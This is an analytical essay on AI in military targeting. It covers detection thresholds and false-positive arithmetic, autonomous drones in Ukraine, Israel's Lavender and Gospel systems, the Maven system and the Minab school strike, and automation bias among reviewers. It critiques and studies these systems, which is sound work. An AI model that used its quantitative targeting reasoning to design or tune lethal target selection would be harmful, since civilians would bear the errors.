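Somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the software flags an object. The table compares two settings for this minimum score, using a hypothetical drone that surveys 10,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. Sensitivity is the share of lawful targets that the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all other objects that it flags.

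| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lawful targets flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Lawful targets missed | 5 | 15 |
| Other objects flagged | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 31% | about 78% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, the false positives outnumber the real targets by more than two to one, because the rate applies to almost 10,000 objects. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. At the loose setting, the software classifies about 99% of the objects correctly, but a program that never flags anything would be right about 99.5% of them.

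The loose setting finds ten more lawful targets than the strict one but adds about ninety wrong flags. If every flag led to an attack, the loose setting would make sense only if destroying one more real target were worth about nine mistaken attacks. Someone might accept a lower threshold to find a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city, but surely not to find a supply truck. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh the value of the target against the harm of a mistake, which is a targeting judgement even if an engineer makes it in a settings file.

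The commander arguably makes the real judgement by deciding whether to use the weapon at all, but only if they know these numbers and how they apply to the place in question. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were lawful targets, the loose setting would flag 900 of them and 90 other objects, so about 91% of its flags would be right. A manufacturer could test the software on a range full of tanks, report that figure honestly and still badly mislead a commander who plans to use the weapon in a town, where lawful targets are rarer.

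The consequences of a wrong flag also depend on whether anyone checks it before an attack. If an analyst reviews every flag, a wrong one may waste only a few minutes, but a weapon that attacks whatever passes the threshold will also attack whatever was flagged by mistake.

### Choosing where to search

With some loitering munitions and drones, a person chooses the area, time and type of target, and software selects the specific object after launch. The number of other objects in the area therefore matters a great deal.

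Suppose the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target 1% of the time, and the area contains 200 civilian vehicles. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one false match is about 87%. With 100 vehicles, the chance of at least one false match is about 63%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about another more likely. In practice, errors often come in groups. If the local post office's vans resemble the profile, for example, the software may match all of them. The average is still two false matches per 200 vehicles, but grouping makes it more likely that a search produces no false matches, and when there is one, there are probably several.

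A weapon that can strike only once may attack a false match before it reaches the real target. Suppose the area also contains one real target, which the software recognises 90% of the time, and the weapon encounters the target and the civilian vehicles in random order, attacking the first match. With 200 civilian vehicles around, it hits the real target about 39% of the time and a civilian vehicle about 60% of the time. With 100 civilian vehicles, the figures are about 57% and 40%, and with ten, about 86% and 5%. In the remaining cases, it finds no match.

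The software is the same in all three cases, but the commander sent the weapon to different places, so much of the agency in such an attack lies in the choice of area. The choice of time also matters, because a weapon that circles over a road for an hour detects many more vehicles than one that circles for five minutes. The commander has this agency only to the extent that somebody can estimate the traffic and the error rate, and the traffic may change after launch. Outlook India also notes that civilians may enter the area or a person's status may change before the weapon strikes.

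Making such weapons safe for busy areas through better recognition alone would be hard. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 3,900 to keep the chance of a false match among 200 vehicles below 5%. To be 95% confident of that rate, a tester would need to show the software roughly 12,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the traffic where the army will fight, and the army may not yet know where that is.

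### What drones in Ukraine select

Much of what news coverage calls AI targeting in Ukraine is terminal guidance towards a target that an operator has already chosen. Software takes over the steering, usually because jamming has cut or could cut the operator's link to the weapon.

The standard Molniya, the cheap Russian drone that also appears in the Zaporizhzhia case, shows that terminal guidance may need little recognition. According to CSIS, the operator locks onto a target, and the software then follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without classifying it as a tank or anything else. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. The operator has made the targeting judgement, although a system that follows contrast could presumably follow the wrong vehicle. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly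 400 Lancets, a more expensive loitering munition.

The Lancet shows the risk of relying on manufacturers' claims. An operator described an aid called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach, and the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of such a strike told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like those of a human pilot. In the usual sequence, a reconnaissance drone finds the target, and a ground station selects it and sends the coordinates and images to the Lancet.

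There is stronger evidence that the V2U, another Russian drone, selects its own targets. Ukrainian examiners found the same kind of Nvidia computer as in Zaporizhzhia, reportedly running YOLOv5, a widely used network that marks objects in an image. V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contacting an operator. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

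CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. It takes this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets as a group. But the V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 still contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones coordinate by recognising marks on each other's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

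It is also unclear what sort of profile the V2U uses. YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a category, but CSIS describes the drone as recognising vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". If the drone does use categories, an investigator can read the list and ask who approved it. Without them, the drone may attack whatever stands out, and an investigator would find it hard to tell what its makers meant it to hit.

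Ukraine may have gone as far. The Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claims, according to Small Wars Journal, that ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar, probably in mid-2024, cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without human input. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this and officially says it does not field such weapons. But Meduza reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Both statements could be true, because forces can test a weapon without fielding it.

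### The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia

The gas station attack is better documented than any of these cases, mainly because the Russians did not encrypt the drone's computer. According to Kramer, this let Ukrainian officials see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code that listed its targets.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module alone shows only that the drone could process images, which it also needed to do to compare the ground with its stored pictures. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile.

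The list of objects in the code is stronger evidence. A drone that only follows a preset route wouldn't need such a list, and without an antenna, no operator could choose from it during flight. The Molniya's usual tracking software wouldn't explain the attack either, because it follows moving objects that an operator has designated, and propane tanks are stationary. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Russia is testing autonomous systems on both the Molniya and the V2U around Zaporizhzhia. One plausible explanation is that engineers put software like the V2U's into the cheaper Molniya.

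The description of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Russia is probably testing drones that select objects. It is somewhat less certain that this drone was selecting objects when it crashed, because reporters saw the wrecks of other drones but not this one.

Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". If he is right, its developers may not have needed a labeller, because a simulation already contains a record of what each object is. The designer who chooses which objects to place and mark takes over the labeller's role.

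Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed these drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. Kramer reports that nobody knows why the Russians chose these targets for the tests. Better recognition would not have protected civilians from this target profile. The software could identify every propane tank correctly and still direct the drone at a civilian gas station, because a propane tank is not a lawful target simply by being a propane tank. Whoever put the tanks on the target list and whoever chose the gas station made the decision to strike it.

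The three people died because the drone could not steer round a building, not, as far as anyone can tell, because of a recognition error. A test of how well the drone recognised tanks would not have revealed this danger.

Investigators may not be able to recover the target profile next time. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the software on its own drones to stop Russia from copying it. If Russia had done the same, investigators could have examined the computer and cameras and seen that there was no antenna, but they could not have read the profile. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, which makes a violation easier to deny.

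### How well the software works

CSIS's March 2025 study of Ukraine reports that drones can now recognise targets from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. Autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Forces could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

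The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. A Ukrainian official quoted in The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 put the hit rate of most units flying small first-person-view drones at 30–50%, and as low as 10% for new pilots. By those figures, the later success rate is about double that of an ordinary unit, not three or four times as high. This comparison is rough because the two sources may count hits differently. CSIS itself notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius".

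These hit rates measure how often a drone reaches the target somebody chose. The official named jamming as the main reason for the misses, so much of the gain probably comes from drones that keep flying after they lose contact, rather than from better recognition. The calculations above depend on the false-positive rate, meaning how often the software would mistake something like a civilian truck for a target, and that rate could be high even for a drone with an excellent hit rate.

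The technology has spread quickly. The website Trench Art dates large-scale AI guidance on small quadcopters to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) relays a report that the software typically works over the last several hundred metres. According to *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes long-range drones that match roads and rivers to stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment from live video.

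The evidence on target selection has also changed. In March 2025, CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present in the war. In June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and adapt the model to new surroundings. The V2Us without modems appeared later that year. Both assessments may well have been right when they were published, but they don't describe the newest Russian drones.

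### Profiles and frightened soldiers

The best argument for target profiles is that people are often very bad at identifying targets. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. After they had been fighting for twenty hours, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

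Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. An army can also test it on thousands of scenes before using it, which isn't possible with a human officer. A Ukrainian developer says in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that an autonomous system can be more perceptive than a person and see a target sooner, although the BBC also found developers wary of relying entirely on AI. Kramer reports that some experts go further and think the law should one day require weapons to have AI, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb falls without any check on what it will hit.

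Human choice does not guarantee restraint either. Human Rights Watch documented at least 45 Russian drone strikes in two districts of the Kherson area that appeared to target civilians deliberately. A weapon with a target profile limited to tanks might have spared these people. But someone has to choose that profile, and the people who ordered or tolerated such strikes could just as easily load a different one.

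Ramos himself draws the opposite conclusion from his mistake. He accepts that software might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in his soldiers' reports, but he would not let it make the decision. He argues that soldiers infer intentions from behaviour and surroundings, while software compares pixels with patterns it has learned. A child crouching at the roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and someone at an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or getting ready to shoot. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground.

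Ramos's own case counts against this argument, because he had a great deal of context and all of it suggested the wrong conclusion. A remote pilot also sees only what the camera shows, but may know that it is market day, or that the same man hung out washing yesterday, and can wait if something seems odd. A small model on a cheap chip has neither that knowledge nor the ability to wait unless a developer included it. Ramos's objection is strong for the drones now in use, but he goes too far when he treats the limitation as a permanent feature of AI, because better sensors and larger models could take in more of the scene.

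Consistency also multiplies errors. If Ramos misreads a ridgeline, the mistake is his alone and probably won't recur in the same form, whereas a model that misclassifies a type of van will do so on every drone that uses it, and Russia launches thousands of drones a month. An army can correct the error on all its drones at once, but only after someone notices it, and drones that explode on their targets don't send back reports.

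Whether a profile improves on the alternative also depends on what the software is allowed to do. Suppose engineers add a recogniser to a guided shell already aimed at a building, and the recogniser can only divert the shell if it detects a child, so a false match wastes one shell. If the same recogniser is instead used to search a town for targets, a false match may kill a family. The experts who want weapons with recognition software have a good case for software that calls off an attack, but that case doesn't extend to software that starts one.

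Profiles are most defensible when an object's appearance is a good guide to its legal status. An enemy tank on a battlefield is recognizable as a tank and is nearly always a lawful target. Appearance is a much less reliable guide with people. A soldier who is trying to surrender wears the same uniform as he did a minute earlier and may be carrying the same rifle, but attacking him is now unlawful. This difference is a good reason for the International Committee of the Red Cross to ask for a ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people, but only strict limits on many others.

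## How machine-made target lists change the work of judging

In most targeting that uses AI, unlike in an attack by an autonomous weapon, a person still accepts or rejects the software's output before a strike. That output is a target nomination, a proposal to add a particular object or person to the target list. The person can catch the software's mistakes only if the nomination includes enough information, they have time to examine it, and they have orders to check.

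### From data to a nomination

Suppose an army is looking for buildings where an armed group stores rockets. A program gathers drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and old intelligence files, and works out which records concern the same building. Even at this stage, it can link an intercepted call that mentions a street to the wrong house, and so record evidence about one house against another.

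The program then scores each building by how closely it resembles weapons stores that analysts have already confirmed. It keeps buildings that score above a threshold, and setting that threshold involves the same trade-off between missed targets and false alarms as in a target profile. It gives each remaining building coordinates, a category such as "weapons store", a summary of the evidence and, in some systems, a suggested weapon.

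The last step is to rank the targets. A developer might have the program multiply each score by the target's military importance on a scale of 1 to 10. A building with a score of 0.6 and an importance of 10 would get 6 points and rank above one with a score of 0.9 and an importance of 5, which would get 4.5. The targets at the top of the list may not be the ones with the best evidence, although a hurried reviewer could easily assume they are.

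An analyst who starts from drone video may see a lorry, some crates and a family on the roof, and has to build a case before anyone calls the place a target. If the analyst finds nothing, the place stays off the list. A reviewer who starts from a machine's nomination gets a building that already has a category and a place in the queue, and looks for a reason to reject it. If the reviewer finds none, the building goes forward, so it can stay on the list because little is known about it.

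The reviewer works from evidence the program selected. If the file has no field for people on the roof, a family there may not appear in it.

Boards and commanders were reviewing other people's nominations long before AI, but they could ask the analyst what had looked suspicious and what else it might have been. When a machine nominates a building, there may be no person who has looked at it. An army can guard against this by requiring reviewers to find their own evidence before they approve. Reviewers then have to judge for themselves whether the building is a target, which slows the process to its earlier pace.

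### Minutes per target

Four reviewers who each work ten hours have 2,400 minutes between them. If the software sends them 100 nominations, they can spend 24 minutes on each. If it sends 1,000, they have 2.4 minutes for each. To keep spending 24 minutes on each, the army would need 40 reviewers or would have to set aside 900 nominations.

Reviewers with less time probably miss more mistakes. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, and reviewers with 24 minutes per nomination catch eight of every ten mistakes. Out of 100 nominations, two wrong ones get through. Now suppose that with 2.4 minutes they catch only three in ten. Out of 1,000 nominations, 70 wrong ones get through, so ten times as many nominations produce 35 times as many mistaken approvals. If reviewers never reject a correct nomination, the override rate falls from 8% to 3%, and a commander who saw only that figure might think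 the software had improved.

A well-run team would not spend the average time on every nomination. If 900 of the 1,000 were tanks in open fields and took a minute each, the team would have 15 minutes for each of the other 100. This is the strongest argument for long lists, but it holds only if someone can tell beforehand which nominations are hard. An old military compound with a settled entry in the database may be a hard case that looks easy.

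### The Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed account of machine-made target lists concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, described a system that marks people as suspected militants. According to Progressive Hub, Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked with AI to generate targets.

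Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, based on features they shared with known members, such as changing phones often. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. A related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), nominates buildings. It generates targets "almost automatically", according to an earlier +972 report cited by The Conversation. The Conversation also describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a person marked by Lavender comes home, often to their family.

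Aviv Kochavi, the former head of the Israeli military, said in a 2023 interview that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the war of May 2021, he said, its new system produced 100 a day, and forces attacked half of them.

One officer told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to the passage quoted in Longreads (2024), this officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that speed, the four reviewers in the example above could get through all 37,000 names in about five days, compared with just over a year at 24 minutes a name.

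The officers also said the army knew from checking a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list became the target of a strike. Checking a person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a civil defence worker whose phone habits resembled a fighter's or a man who shared a fighter's name.

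In Nordot's account, the sources said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander. The sources also said officers treated the machine's output "as if it were a human decision".

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm for each strike.

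Part of the disagreement may come from some accounts describing the rules and others describing practice, since a directive can require an independent examination while officers in a hurry spend 20 seconds. Nadibaidze similarly suggests, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, that the Gospel and Lavender may have started as databases for analysts, but that in practice the military seems to have used them to validate targets.

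The denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with other evidence. The head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a university talk in early 2023 that The Guardian later reported. He described software that starts from known members of a group and ranks other people by how closely they resemble them, and said his unit had used it to find new targets in 2021. He also insisted that people made the decisions.

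Most early coverage, including Fortune (2024), repeated Abraham's findings and so adds no independent support. The New York Times did its own reporting for a December 2024 investigation, interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewing military records. Its reporters found that the army used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and then began finding new ones with an unproven method that relied heavily on AI. This makes Abraham's general picture quite credible. The 20-second and 10% figures still depend mainly on his sources, and the Israeli military has not released records showing how long reviewers took or how many names they rejected.

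### What the orders changed

Commanders' orders, as well as software, shaped what happened in Gaza. The New York Times found that on October 7, 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack that started the war, Israeli commanders authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. People set that limit, and an army working from paper files could have issued the same order. Israel's military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said that its forces complied with the law.

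The army also decided, by order, to let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the reasons and to pursue junior fighters at home. The sources said it didn't want to spend staff time on people of so little military importance. Reviewers therefore had the least time for attacks on junior fighters asleep among their relatives, which need careful judgement because they are among the hardest to justify.

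Without the software, the army could hardly have produced 37,000 names within weeks, and a general permission to attack junior members would have applied to far fewer people. An order to strike people at home is also of little use unless the army knows when they get there, and Where's Daddy? provided that information. Because the orders and the software multiplied each other's effects, it makes little sense to say that either caused a fixed share of the deaths.

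Israel was already using machine-generated targets on a large scale in the May 2021 war, yet about 250 people died in Gaza in eleven days, far fewer than in the same number of days in October 2023. A long target list therefore does not by itself produce killing on the scale of 2023. The comparison is rough, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the orders, because the two wars had very different aims.

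### Maven and the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone video with software. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the system now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. The article also reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ranks the targets within Maven, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

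In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters, states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28, and 5,500 by March 11. That is roughly 400 a day after the first day.

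To work out how long people spent reviewing each target, one needs to know how many people reviewed the targets and when they started, as well as the strike rate. Many people work in parallel, and planners can prepare fixed targets months before a war. Striking 1,000 targets in a day therefore does not mean that each got less than a minute and a half of review.

Comparing strikes before and after a force adopts the software is nearly as unreliable. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) repeats figures for Somalia that The Intercept published with the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars attributed 64 strikes to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. Documented civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 39 to about 52 per 100 strikes.

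The Intercept also reports other changes in the same period. The US government had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened its targeting rules, lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes, and private contractors played a larger role. Any of these could have raised the number of strikes without Maven. The same account describes one attack that is better evidence that software affects what forces strike. During a 2019 operation in Barisha, Syria, Maven identified a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground ordered an attack on it.

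### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report whose sources include unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

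The best-supported cause is an outdated database entry. The site had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US intelligence still listed it as a Guard facility. Walls had separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database planners used for targeting.

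Before the war, staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets. It was among those recommended for the first day. Drawing up such lists had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The officials said some personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting weaknesses in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

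In March, American officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology. Former officials quoted by Semafor said the same. This is compatible with the later account, because people had left the wrong entry in the database and the software may have copied it onto a list without anyone checking it again.

There is no public evidence that an AI model mistook the school for a military building. Military Times cites Defense Department data that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but this has little bearing on Minab because the label came from the database. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the available reporting also does not show that an AI system decided on the attack independently. Nobody has said publicly why the site ranked so high, who approved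 it or how long they took.

Planners without Maven might well have chosen the same building. The naval division of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Central Command's list, and the database listed the site as the Guard's. Old data can lead armed forces to strike the wrong building even without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because the databases meant to prevent such mistakes still had the embassy at its old address. One intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned to say so, but failed to stop the attack.

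The expectation that Maven would flag bad intelligence could still have affected reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who believes that software has checked the age of the evidence has more reason to approve a target when no warning appears than one who knows that nobody has checked. If the officials are right, the expectation changed how people judged, as the relational view of agency predicts, and this could happen without any fault in the software. The effect resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over one's own assessment, except that here people relied on output that the machine never gave. But staff in any large organisation may assume that another office has done the checking, so a test would have to compare trust in Maven with trust in colleagues.

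Palantir has since added a function that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the matter, who says it has already caught some anomalies. The function could help a great deal by showing reviewers evidence against a target. It also gives staff more reason to treat a target as cleared when Maven flags nothing, so its value depends on how often it misses such evidence.

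The officials blamed haste and staff cuts as well as software. The administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalize the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school.

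In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding on verification concerns the attacker's duty, so it would stand whether the target list came from Maven or from paper records.

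### What Congress has learned

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI systems helped staff process vast amounts of information while people kept final authority over what to attack and when. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, also believes a person made the final decision on Minab. They may well be right, but that doesn't show what the person knew or checked.

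*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Defense Department, so the testimony is useful as argument but can't settle what happened inside Central Command.

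The people who could settle the question have not done so publicly. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the Minab report in April, and the command has held it since. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, cites sources who say Pentagon officials now intend to withhold it until at least after the elections. Draft language in both chambers of Congress would compel its release.

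Three senior senators have separately asked inspectors general to investigate reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated data at Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. Another senator, Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, said there was "no reason to believe" AI had any part in targeting in Iran, but that she needed to know for a fact, according to *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* from the Iranian outlet ABNA24. Cooper's statement contradicts her first claim. It is remarkable that she was still unsure, since her committee oversees the Pentagon.

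### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. Prediction here means using data to fill in missing information, such as whether a building holds a command post. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the post is worth the danger to the family next door. With machine learning, prediction takes less work. When one of two things that people use together becomes easier to get, demand for the other usually rises, much as cheaper printers increase spending on ink. An army with 1,000 predicted targets has more judgements to make than an army with ten.

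They say automation works best when the data are good and the goal is clear. If the data are good but the goal is hard to specify, people and machines have to share the work. If the goal is clear but the data are poor, they warn of "premature automation", in which a system efficiently pursues the wrong thing. Minab fits this description well, since the planners knew they wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but the record of its location was out of date.

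The opposing view is that volume and speed displace judgement. *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that armed forces come to value efficiency for its own sake and neglect what they can't measure. For example, the US sent Human Terrain Teams to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather knowledge of local society. As remote surveillance and targeting came to dominate the wars, the military arguably set that work aside because it didn't fit the established way of handling information. The paper also cites the historian Martin van Creveld, who observed that the Pentagon introduced computers to cope with too much information and then had even more of it to process.

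In a 2021 book published under a pen name, an Israeli intelligence commander called people a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them. An army that sees approval as a bottleneck will want to speed it up, and the easiest way is to spend less time on each target.

Both sides could be right, because judgement can become more valuable while there is less of it. Another look at a current satellite image of Minab would have been more valuable than almost anything else Central Command's staff did that week, but nobody took it. The two sides differ on how armed forces will respond. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect them to build larger and more complex organisations around judgement as its value rises.

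| | If forces respond by adding judgement | If volume and speed crowd it out | Reports from Gaza and Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | More analysts, lawyers and reviewers as lists grow | The same number or fewer, for longer lists | Central Command's civilian harm team fell from ten to one |
| Time per nomination | Steady, and longer for hard cases | Falls as lists grow | About 20 seconds for one officer in Gaza; no figure for Minab |
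| Override rate | Close to the software's error rate | Well below the error rate | No public figure for either war |

The staffing evidence supports the pessimists less strongly than it seems to. Hegseth cut the civilian harm teams as a matter of policy, and could have done so even if Maven had never existed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University provides a better test. She reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven in exercises could match a targeting cell of about 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect the opposite, at least inside the cell. But an exercise isn't a demanding test of legal review or civilian harm, and the corps may have needed more people elsewhere to maintain the data.

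If the officer's account of 20-second reviews in Gaza is accurate and typical, it is a very clear case of crowding out. But an order had removed the requirement to examine the evidence, and that order would also have shortened reviews of a list that people had drawn up.

Override rates would be the most useful of the three, and their absence is frustrating because software can record every rejection automatically. If the 10% error rate for Lavender is right, careful reviewers should have rejected about one name in ten. A rejection rate of 1% would mean that reviewers were missing most of the mistakes.

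A defender of Goldfarb and Lindsay could answer that judgement had simply moved to the Israeli commanders who decided, once for thousands of strikes, how many civilian deaths to accept for each class of target. That was a judgement of great consequence, but each strike still requires a decision about whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the advantage of that particular attack. An officer can't make that decision from a fixed limit on deaths, because the limit doesn't account for what killing a particular person at a particular time would achieve.

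The best argument for speed is that some targets are exposed only briefly. A missile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, so a staff that takes an hour to approve the strike will be too late to stop the missile or hit the launcher. Software that finds the launcher sooner can even give the reviewer more time, provided the commander doesn't use the time saved to pursue more targets.

That argument covers only targets that move or are about to do harm. The planners in February also wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a reason to strike many sites at once, but not to leave checking them until the last minute. The school in Minab had stood behind its own wall for about nine years, so planners could have checked it long before the war.

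## How people respond to machine recommendations in experiments

Because experimenters set the right answer to each case, they can count the bad recommendations a reviewer catches, the bad ones the reviewer accepts and the good ones the reviewer rejects. The public record from Gaza and Iran doesn't include these counts. But the experiments use artificial cases, and many of the reviewers are students or members of the public.

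### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to make commission errors, in which they act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If staff at US Central Command skipped a check on the school in Minab because Maven had flagged nothing, they made an omission error.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on an AI system more than its reliability justifies. They define the opposite, "algorithm aversion", as rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite good evidence for relying on the algorithm.

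Both definitions depend on how good the advice is. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time and the software is right 95% of the time. If the reviewer can't tell which cases the software gets wrong, deferring to it isn't a bias, because overruling it on a hunch would usually make things worse. Deferring will still sometimes lead to a wrongful strike. So neither a single bad outcome nor a high rate of agreement is enough to show that someone trusts a machine too much.

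Military accidents have involved both deferring to automated systems and rejecting their output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

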